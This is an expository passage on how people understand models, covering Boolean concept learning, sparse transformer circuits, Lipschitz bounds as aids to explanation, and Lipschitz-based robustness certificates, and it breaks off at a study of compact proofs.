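People who use a model often can't read its formula and have to work out what it does from its outputs. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, studied a simple version of this problem. He showed 215 people drawings of amoebas that differed in up to four yes-or-no features, such as whether the nucleus was large. Some of the amoebas belonged to a new species. People saw all the amoebas, separated into members and non-members of the species, for 10 to 20 seconds, and then had to classify them one by one from memory.

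Feldman measured the difficulty of each species by its *Boolean complexity*, the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", which has a complexity of 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened and has a complexity of 4.

Across 41 kinds of species, people made more mistakes as complexity increased and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. Within the six families of species that Feldman tested, complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variation, but two of the families have only three members, and a straight line easily fits three points.

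Six of these species allow a comparison between length and regularity. Each has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, and includes four of the eight possible amoebas. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins ranked them by difficulty in 1961. Yes-or-no features don't have slopes, but a close equivalent is the number of an amoeba's features that would move it into or out of the species if changed alone. The last column gives the average of this number over all eight amoebas.

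| Type | Members of the species | Difficulty rank | Boolean complexity | Changes that matter (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| III | a is absent and b and c aren't both present, or a and c are present without b | 3–5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| IV | at most one of a, b and c is present | 3–5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| V | a is absent and b and c aren't both present, or all three are present | 3–5 | 6 | 2 |
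| VI | an even number of a, b and c are present | 6 | 10 | 3 |

Complexity and sensitivity both correctly identify the easiest and hardest types. In type VI, the hardest, changing any one feature changes membership, so the rule is as irregular as possible. Only complexity correctly ranks the types in between. People found type II easier than types III and IV, although membership is more sensitive to changes in type II.

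Monotonicity doesn't predict the order either. Type IV is monotone, because adding a feature can only remove an amoeba from the species, whereas in type II the effect of feature a depends on feature b. For these six rules, formula length predicts difficulty better than regularity. This conclusion depends heavily on type II's rank, and it may not carry over to numerical features, where people can fill in values between the ones they have seen.

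A rule's measured length also depends on which logical operations are allowed, which is the same problem as the choice of computer. If "exclusive or" were allowed as a basic operation, type VI would need three feature mentions instead of ten. That would make it shorter than type III, yet people find type VI the hardest of all the types. Feldman's measure works partly because "and", "or" and "not" seem to be close to the concepts people use.

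In a commentary accompanying the paper, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would generalise beyond Boolean concepts. There is some evidence that it does. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) tested two-dimensional categories ranging from simple to highly irregular and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them.

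### When a shorter description doesn't help

In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the two-feature formula was the easiest to simulate. Their published test statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 participants) and about 1 in the second (750 participants).

People also seem to remember a short formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the formula's two coefficients and used them in their own estimates.

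But the short formula did not make people follow the model's advice more closely. The third experiment, with about 1,000 participants, measured this with the *weight of advice*,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. This matters because on ordinary apartments people would have done better, on average, by copying the model than by adjusting its price.

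Whether people saw a formula at all seemed to matter more for noticing errors than how long it was, so the fourth experiment (800 participants) used only the two-feature model. A visible formula may have made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just had in mind. People who could see the formula had just calculated a price that was far too high, while people who couldn't had guessed a lower one, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the odd layout. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the effect remained, so this kind of anchoring can't fully explain it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload, though two coefficients are not much information to take in. Perhaps the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment.

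The researchers, however, used the formula to find the error and designed the strange apartments to exploit it. They note that this would have been much harder with a model they couldn't see into. The short formula therefore helped people who were looking for a flaw, though not those who were pricing apartments.

People may even find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) paid 390 people online for nearly 3,000 judgments in five experiments. In the experiments on length, people said which of two rules was more plausible, a short one or a long one. Both rules made the same kind of prediction, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous or a country has many traffic deaths, and covered about the same number of cases. People weakly preferred the longer rule in two of the four subject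 areas, and there was no evidence overall that they preferred shorter ones.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. A rule with more conditions can sound better supported. The content of the conditions also matters. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people rated "many events take place" highly as a reason for a city's good quality of life, but not a rule based on the number of records made there and the number of companies.

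Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments gave people different tasks. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. Their participants never had to apply a rule, so their experiments don't show that longer rules are easier to use. The experiments of Lage and colleagues don't show that people find short rules convincing.

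According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pazzani and others found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity constraints. One such constraint is that a worse test result should never count as evidence of better health. This finding links a regularity property to plausibility, but the experts were comparing the rules with what they already knew about the subject. They would presumably have found a monotone rule that pointed in the wrong direction no more plausible than one that reversed direction.

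Lage and colleagues also found no clear effect on accuracy, whereas Slack and colleagues found one for trees. Either the instruction to put accuracy first or the practice questions, which removed most of the people likely to make mistakes, could explain the difference. The two studies also disagree about changes to an input. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for questions about a swapped feature than for running the rules. With Slack and colleagues' trees, people did equally well on both kinds of question, but they had just run the tree on the original case, so they already had half of the answer.

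A short model is also different from a short explanation of a long one. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others in which fuller explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. That needn't contradict Lage and colleagues' own results, because their rules were the entire model and a shorter list left nothing out, whereas a shorter explanation of a complicated system usually omits something that affects its behaviour.

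### Small circuits in language models

The models in these experiments are tiny compared with a language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to understand by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Python code. A network's weights are parameters that determine how strongly one part of it affects another. During training, the researchers repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

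They measured interpretability by the size of a *circuit*, the part of the network that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text that opened with a double one. For each task, a search procedure froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average activity while keeping performance above a target. The score is the average number of connections left. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

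Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand. To check it, they chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text.

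A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average, causing the model to close the list with one bracket when it needed two. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

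Predicting an error in advance is much better evidence of understanding than a count of connections. But the researchers who made the prediction had also built the model and studied the circuit. The paper's main text reports no experiment in which other people used the circuits, and no comparison with what the same researchers could have learned from an ordinary model in a day. The circuits are also less self-contained than their size suggests. The parts involved in the bracket task have about 1,500 connections in total, and Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

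A model can have smaller circuits and still take longer to describe. When Gao and colleagues made a network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits shrank. But a larger network takes more bits to specify, since one has to identify which of its many possible connections are in use. Having fewer connections per neuron seems to have helped. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

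A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), scores single weights instead of whole circuits. It defines an interpretable weight by two complementary checks and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models pass, far more than in ordinary models. Someone who can explain each weight may still be unable to predict what the network will do, because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

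Sparsity doesn't limit how quickly a network's output can change, either. The chain of 40 units described earlier has only a handful of connections per unit, yet its graph has more than a million straight pieces. Limiting the rate of change requires restricting the function itself, for example by limiting its Lipschitz constant.

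## What a Lipschitz bound tells a person about a function

A *Lipschitz bound* is a proven upper limit on a function's Lipschitz constant. Someone who knows the bound and has seen the model's output for one input can roughly predict its outputs for similar inputs, even if the model has millions of parameters. This is the best argument that a small Lipschitz constant makes a model easier to understand.

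### Reasoning from similar cases

Suppose a person knows a bound L and has seen the output f(x) for an input x. Then for any other input x′,

f(x) − L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(x) + L · ‖x − x′‖

The apartment model has L = $1,000 per square foot when the number of bathrooms is held fixed, and it prices a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet at $840,000. From those two facts alone, a person can conclude that the model prices a one-bathroom apartment of 760 square feet between $830,000 and $850,000.

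Each additional case can narrow the range further, because the output must satisfy every limit. Suppose the model prices 700 square feet at $790,000 and 800 square feet at $890,000. The first price implies at most $840,000 for 750 square feet, and the second implies at least $840,000, so the price must be exactly $840,000. If both known prices were $840,000, the price at 750 square feet could be anything from $790,000 to $890,000. In general, two cases a distance D apart whose outputs differ by Δ leave a range of width LD − |Δ| at the midpoint between them. For a given distance, the bound is least informative when the two known outputs are equal, which is probably when people would feel most confident guessing.

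This range is the narrowest a person can get from the same information. McShane proved in 1934 that if known outputs are consistent with a bound L, some function on the whole space has those outputs and satisfies the same bound. Every value in the range is therefore the output of some function that satisfies the bound and fits all the cases the person has seen. *Active Local Learning* (2020) uses McShane's theorem to count Lipschitz functions.

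People also have to think of doing this calculation and get it right, and Slack and colleagues' results suggest that many won't. Even for people who do it reliably, the argument holds only if the mathematical distance matches what they regard as similar and L times that distance is small compared with the differences they care about.

### Distance and similarity

The ordinary distance between two apartments depends on the units. If one coordinate is the number of bathrooms and the other is the number of square feet, the apartment model has

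L = √(350,000² + 1,000²) ≈ 350,001

An extra 10 square feet is a distance of 10, so the bound allows the price to change by $3.5 million. If we measure floor area in blocks of 350 square feet instead, L rises to about 495,000, but 10 square feet is now a distance of 0.029, so the bound allows a change of about $14,000. The model is the same in both cases, and the actual change is $10,000.

Plumb and colleagues avoid arbitrary units by rescaling every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This is sensible, but it makes distances depend on the dataset. If nearly all the apartments in the data have one bathroom, a second bathroom counts as a large difference, whether or not buyers see it that way.

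The problem is worse for images. Plumb and colleagues call features *semantic* if people can reason about them and understand what a change in their values means, as with a person's income. Pixels are their standard example of features that aren't semantic. In a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten 5, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8. Turning six black pixels white, which might close a gap and make the 5 look like a 6, moves it only about 2.4. A Lipschitz bound therefore allows the output to change more in the first case than in the second, although people would say only the second changed the digit.

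A person who judges by intuition how similar two inputs are may expect the outputs to be close when the Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee it. Using the mathematical distance avoids this mistake, but the person then has to calculate input distances that may mean little to them.

### How far apart typical inputs are

Even if the distance is the right one, most cases may be too far apart for the bound to help. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, an output between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Over 100 inputs this adds up to about 16.7, so two random cases are about √16.7 ≈ 4.1 apart. The bound allows their outputs to differ by up to 4.1, but outputs between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

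Seeing more cases hardly helps. A known case gives no information about a new one unless it is less than 1 away, and the nearest of a million random cases will almost certainly be more than 2 away. A person would need at least 2 × 10³⁹ random cases to have one less than 1 away for even half of all new inputs. To predict an output to within 0.1 from a single known case, they would need a case that typically differs by no more than 0.01 on each of the 100 inputs.

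The worst case overstates how much outputs usually vary. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, a function with L = 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/π ≈ 0.32, regardless of the number of inputs. This follows from the Poincaré inequality, which limits a function's variance in terms of its average squared slope. For example, (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/10 has L = 1 and can take any value from 0 to 10, but its standard deviation is only 0.29, so someone who always guesses 5 will usually be close. The bound on the standard deviation does tell a person something about the model, but they could learn the same thing from a list of typical outputs, and it doesn't help them tell which inputs produce unusually high or low outputs.

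Ordinary training doesn't keep L near 1, either. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small network to sort points in a 10 × 10 square into three classes. The steepest slope they found was about 136 at the training points and about 144 among a million points across the square. Multiplying together the bounds for each layer, the usual way to prove a bound for the whole network, gave 389. Under that bound, moving a point by 0.01 could change the output by as much as 3.9.

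The gap was far larger for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, whose proven bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope Khromov and Singh measured on a sample of images. They argue that the measured slope is much closer than the bound to the *effective* Lipschitz constant, their term for what matters in practice, which is the steepest slope in and around the region the data occupy. To check this on a smaller classifier, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes at the blends were less than twice as steep. A measured slope is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't a guarantee, because the function could be steeper somewhere nobody sampled.

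A single value of L also describes the steepest part of the function, which in the three-class example was near the boundaries between classes. Someone who applies the same L everywhere will overestimate how much the output can change in the interior of a class, where most of the points may be.

### A table of the whole function

A person could also use a table that covers all possible inputs, instead of reasoning from one case to another. Rao derives an upper limit on the complexity of an explanation from such a table. Suppose f has d inputs between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz bound L. Dividing each side of the input cube into m equal parts gives mᵈ cells, and the explanation g returns f's value at the centre of the cell containing the input.

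The points furthest from a cell's centre are its corners. They are 1/(2m) away in each of the d directions, which is a distance of √d/(2m). Therefore

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ L√d/(2m)

and the error is at most δ if m ≥ L√d/(2δ). The table shows how many cells this takes when L = 1 and δ = 0.1.

| Inputs | Cells per side | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
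| 100 | 50 | about 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

A Lipschitz bound probably helps people most when the function has only one or two inputs. Five numbers or a picture with 64 coloured squares are easy to read, and the bound guarantees that the function stays within 0.1 of them. Without a bound, the function could have a tall, narrow spike between any two points that a person has checked. But the table doesn't show whether the output rises or falls within a cell. For example, the earlier function sin(100x)/100 also has L = 1, but its five entries would all be within 0.01 of zero, so the table wouldn't show its oscillations.

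With ten inputs the table is useless to a person. Rao gives its length as O((L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ)) bits and concludes that explanations of Lipschitz functions become exponentially more complex as the number of inputs grows. But the formula leaves out the factor (√d/2)ᵈ, which can be ignored only if d is fixed. The factor is about 98 for ten inputs and 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. More importantly, the table shows only that an explanation of this length is sufficient, and some Lipschitz functions have much shorter ones. For example, f(x) = x₁ returns its first input and ignores the rest.

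### How long explanations have to be

Rao's Theorem 3.4 tries to supply the missing lower limit. According to the theorem, if f has a Lipschitz constant of L and an explanation has a complexity of at most k bits, then the largest error is at least a constant times

L / 2ᵏᐟᵈ

The theorem can't be true of every Lipschitz function. A short program computes the linear function f(x) = L·x₁ exactly, so this function has a short explanation with zero error, but the theorem requires the error to be positive. The theorem also contradicts Rao's own result that any function can serve as its own perfect explanation.

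Rao's proof has two errors. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits, and Rao infers that a single explanation can divide the cube into at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ regions and must be constant on each. But the number of programs doesn't limit how many values one program can return, and the program for x₁ returns a different value for every value of x₁. Rao then assumes that f varies by *at least* L times the width of the largest region, but a Lipschitz bound means it varies by *at most* that much.

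Even if the theorem were true, it wouldn't support Rao's claim that the exponential growth is unavoidable. Solving its bound for k gives a minimum length that grows roughly in proportion to d log d. For ten inputs, L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that minimum is only about 30 bits, compared with a table of a trillion cells.

A correct lower limit exists, but it applies to the class of Lipschitz functions as a whole. It uses *covering numbers*, which Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, used to measure the size of sets of functions. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. If every function in the class has an explanation of B bits with an error of at most ε, there can be only 2ᴮ different explanations, so

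2ᴮ ≥ N(ε), and therefore B ≥ log₂ N(ε)

Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, proves that N(ε) is enormous by building a large family of functions out of small bumps. A slight variation gives concrete numbers for L = 1 and an error of 0.1:

1. Mark every point in the cube whose coordinates are all multiples of 0.25. There are five per side, so n = 5ᵈ points in total, and no two are closer than 0.25.
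2. Start with a function that equals 0.5 everywhere. At each marked point, add either a cone-shaped bump 0.125 high or a dent 0.125 deep, with sides of slope 1. None of them overlap, so the function still has L = 1.
3. There are two choices at each of n points, which makes 2ⁿ functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 at some marked point, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both.
4. There are only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. At least one of the functions therefore needs an explanation of n bits or more.

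This comes to 5 bits for one input, 25 for two, about 9.8 million for ten and 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. This length is typical of the family, because fewer than one in a thousand of its functions have an explanation shorter than n − 10 bits. In the other direction, *Active Local Learning* shows that log₂ N(ε) is at most on the order of (L/ε)ᵈ for a cube with sides of length 1. So when d is fixed and the error is small, no method that works for all Lipschitz functions can do very much better than a grid.

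So the length of an explanation must grow exponentially if the method has to work for every Lipschitz function. But Lanthaler points out that a limit on the whole class doesn't automatically apply to any one member, since a code designed for a single function needs hardly any bits. He also proves that "generic" Lipschitz functions, which are typical in a technical, topological sense, are hard to approximate when their inputs are themselves functions and so have infinitely many dimensions. Both results show that a Lipschitz bound alone can't guarantee a short explanation, but neither shows that a trained model needs a long one, because a trained model isn't a random pattern of bumps and dents.

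Accepting a small *average* error makes the problem easier in theory. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates Lipschitz functions of many inputs with low-degree polynomials. If L = 1 and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, a polynomial of degree 99 is enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1, however many inputs there are. But a general polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. Lanthaler finds that with infinitely many inputs, the required number of bits is exponential in a power of 1/ε even for average error.

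### Rescaling a classifier

The bound is even less informative about a classifier's decisions. Suppose a lender scales income to a number x between 0 and 1 and approves an application if the score 50x − 20 is positive. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 50. Dividing it by 50 gives x − 0.4, which has a constant of 1 and is positive for exactly the same applicants. Similarly, dividing all the scores of any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant L by L makes it *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that 1 is a valid bound, without changing which class has the highest score.

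Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) against the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to be good classifiers. They accept that the limit is real in regression, where the output is a quantity such as a price. For example, the function 50x rises by 50 between 0 and 1, while a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 1, so any 1-Lipschitz approximation of 50x must be off by at least 24.5 somewhere in that interval.

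Rescaling does change the probabilities that a classifier reports. Software usually converts a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An applicant with x = 0.5 has an original score of 5, or 99%, but a rescaled score of 0.1, or 52%. Developers can undo this by multiplying the rescaled score by 50 before the conversion. *LiST* (2026) states that dividing the scores by a number τ, called the *temperature*, has the same effect as dividing the Lipschitz constant by τ. A classifier's Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless one also knows how the model converts scores into probabilities, or how far the score is from the point where the decision changes. Dividing that gap by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a distance the input can move while the decision provably stays the same.

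Béthune and colleagues also prove a stronger result that doesn't involve rescaling an existing network. If a set of inputs is divided into two classes with a gap between them, however small the gap or complicated the boundary, some 1-Lipschitz function is positive on one class and negative on the other. Their example is the *signed distance function*, which is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some distance can't change its distance to the boundary by more than that. If two inputs are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary can't add up to more than the length of the line.

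A 1-Lipschitz neural network can also separate two such classes without error. To show this, Béthune and colleagues trained one on a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve with hundreds of tiny corners. They trained another on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network learned 99.96% of the random labels. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, but its decisions on those photographs follow no pattern that anyone could explain.

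Feldman's amoebas show that a rule people learn easily can have the same Lipschitz constant as one they struggle with. Each amoeba has three yes-or-no features, so it can be represented as a corner of a cube by writing each feature as 0 or 1. Suppose members of the species score ½ and the others score −½. Different corners are at least 1 apart, so these scores satisfy L = 1 whatever the rule is, and by McShane's theorem they extend to a 1-Lipschitz function on the whole cube. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the same for the rule that people find easiest ("a is absent") and the one they find hardest ("an even number of a, b and c are present"), and so is the distance of every amoeba's score from zero.

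These results are about which functions exist, and training may not find the complicated ones. In another experiment by Béthune and colleagues, each class consisted of one large cluster of points and one small one. The loss (the quantity that training minimises) had its own temperature, which in their version multiplies the scores. At a high temperature, a 1-Lipschitz network fitted all the clusters, but at a low temperature it treated the small ones as noise. Limiting the Lipschitz constant can therefore lead to simpler decisions when the loss is set up to favour them. The bound is the same either way, so a person has to look at the decisions to find out whether they are simpler.

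### If the data have few dimensions

Defenders of Lipschitz bounds can reply that real inputs don't fill a 100-dimensional cube. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and an apartment's floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together. If the data lie on or near a curve or surface with few dimensions, most of the cube is irrelevant.

The mathematics supports this reply. Lanthaler's argument works for any set of inputs, and the number of bits depends on how many well-separated points fit into that set. The number of table entries depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the set. *Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator* (2021) expresses that number of balls using the *doubling dimension*, which is low if a few balls of half the size can always cover a larger one. Suppose all the data lie along a winding curve of length 20 inside the 100-dimensional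 cube. With L = 1, a table with one entry for every 0.2 of the curve's length has an error of at most 0.1 and needs 100 entries, compared with 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹ for the whole cube.

This would also make the argument from similar cases work, because a person who had seen a few hundred examples spread along the curve would always have one close to a new input. But the number of dimensions has to be very small. If the data fill a ten-dimensional region the size of a unit cube, the grid method still needs about a trillion cells. The number of dimensions a particular dataset occupies has to be found empirically, because none of these theorems determines it.

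A short table along a curve may not be readable, either. To use it, a person has to work out where a new case lies on the curve, and that position may be a complicated combination of all 100 inputs with no everyday name. Having few dimensions also doesn't make the mathematical distance match people's sense of similarity.

The reply also covers only inputs that resemble the data. People often want to understand a model to predict what it will do with an unusual case, and a table built from ordinary apartments would have no entry for the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A bound that holds everywhere would still apply, but even the most similar ordinary apartment might differ so much that the bound would allow almost any price.

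## Lipschitz bounds in verification

A Lipschitz bound is usually too weak to predict a model's output for a distant input. Engineers mostly use it to prove that no small change to an input will alter a classifier's decision, and a computer can produce this proof for a model that nobody understands. Researchers have also written proofs that seem to depend on understanding the model, but so far only for a very small network.

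### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose a model chooses between two classes by computing a score f(x) and checking whether it is positive or negative. If L is a valid Lipschitz bound, moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L·r. The score can't reach zero as long as L·r is less than |f(x)|, so the decision is the same for every input closer to x than

r = |f(x)| / L

This distance is the *certified radius* at x. A score of 0.6 with L = 2 gives a radius of 0.3. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies the score and L by the same number.

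With more than two classes, the radius depends on the *margin*, the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius as the margin divided by √2·L. The √2 appears because one score can fall while another rises, so if the list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap between two of them can shrink by up to √2·s.

A classifier can look very confident about a decision that a tiny change to the input would reverse. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. The other network, which was 1-Lipschitz, had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change could alter its decision.

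### Multiplying layer bounds

Calculating a certified radius requires a value for L. The simplest method is to multiply the bounds of the network's layers. If two successive layers each at most double distances, together they at most quadruple them. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give L = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a score of 0.6 has a certified radius of only about 0.0006.

The true constant can be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first of two coordinates and halve the second, while the even-numbered layers do the opposite. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but each pair returns its input unchanged, so the whole network has a constant of 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

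Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on small networks with two inputs, where a computer can search a fine grid for the steepest slope. They also tested a tighter bound that takes neighbouring layers in pairs.

| Layers | Product of layer bounds | Bound from pairs of layers | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
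| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For ten layers, the product is more than a thousand times the steepest slope. For AlexNet, an early deep-learning image classifier, the product was 36 million and the improved method gave about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux couldn't tell how much that overestimated the steepest slope, because AlexNet has too many inputs for a grid search.

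They also proved that computing the exact constant is *NP-hard*, even for networks with two layers. This means that a method that was fast for every such network would also quickly solve a huge family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Their proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of n hidden units. Each unit is either off or contributes its own vector of slopes, and every combination of on and off units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector one can make by adding up some of these n vectors. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and finding the one with the longest sum is a known NP-hard problem.

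This result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out good bounds for particular networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the product with an optimisation problem over the whole network, and reports bounds that almost match the true constant on networks that classify handwritten digits.

### Networks built to have small bounds

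Another solution is to design the network so that every layer has a bound of 1, which keeps the product at 1 for any number of layers. Many designs use *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get them: penalise stretching during training, calculate the weights with a formula that can only produce orthogonal matrices, or restrict each training step so that the weights stay orthogonal. Training also has to reward large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has valid certificates that cover input changes too small to be useful.

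*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used the restricted training steps to build 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its best model for small changes classified 57.0% of test images correctly. It classified 41.2% correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255 ≈ 0.14, which equals a change of 36 of the 255 brightness steps in one colour value of one pixel. A model trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, so training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

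Network size helped less than one might infer from these numbers. The best earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison had 86 million parameters and certified 40.7% of images at the smaller radius. That was only half a point less, although the earlier network also trained on artificially generated images. The gain was larger at a radius of 1, where the earlier record was 14.2%.

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, multiply parts of the input by one another. Like x², these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed how attention scales these products, averaged each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, and removed a standard normalisation step. They also limited how far the weight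 matrices could stretch their inputs after each training step.

This worked well on a small scale. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in Shakespeare. Its prediction error was also lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. They matched the ordinary model by allowing more stretching and training on four times as much text, but the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Dividing even a score of 100 by that bound gives a uselessly small radius of about 10⁻²⁶².

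The 10²⁶⁴ bound is probably a huge overestimate, because that model operated very far from the worst case the bound allows for. Across a batch of 393,000 pieces of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the traditional design for images.

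Distance is also hard to interpret for text. Newhouse and colleagues' bounds apply to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and a small change to those numbers may not correspond to any change in wording. Brau and colleagues mention work by Abad Rocamora and others, who measure distance by counting edits instead. A radius of 2 then means that no two edits can change the decision, which is much easier to understand.

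### What a certificate leaves open

Given the model's weights, a valid Lipschitz bound for each layer and the class scores for one input, an auditor can check a certificate using only arithmetic. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the inputs are photographs or loan applications, or what the classes mean. Even Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels has a certified radius at every input where one class scores higher than all the others.

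The auditor does need to trust the software. Programs commonly estimate how much a layer stretches its input by refining a value step by step. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the original software for one certification method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more of the digits than that percentage allows.

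Even a valid certificate shows only that a decision is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that the model is also wrong on nearby inputs. A lender's model that approves everybody has an infinite certified radius for every applicant. A large radius can also prove that a model makes a mistake. If whitening six pixels turns a 5 into a 6, the two images are about 2.4 apart, so a model with a certified radius of 3 around the 5 gives both images the same label and must be wrong about one of them.

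Certificates help people predict the effect of a change, which is one of the tests of understanding, but only for changes inside the radius, where the decision always stays the same. A rejected loan applicant could learn from a certificate that a raise of less than $2,000 won't help, but not whether a bigger raise would, or whether income affects the decision at all. If the model were a simple income threshold, the applicant could learn both by looking at the threshold.

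### Shorter proofs and understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that verification and understanding can support each other. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, starting from different random weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, using as little computation as possible.

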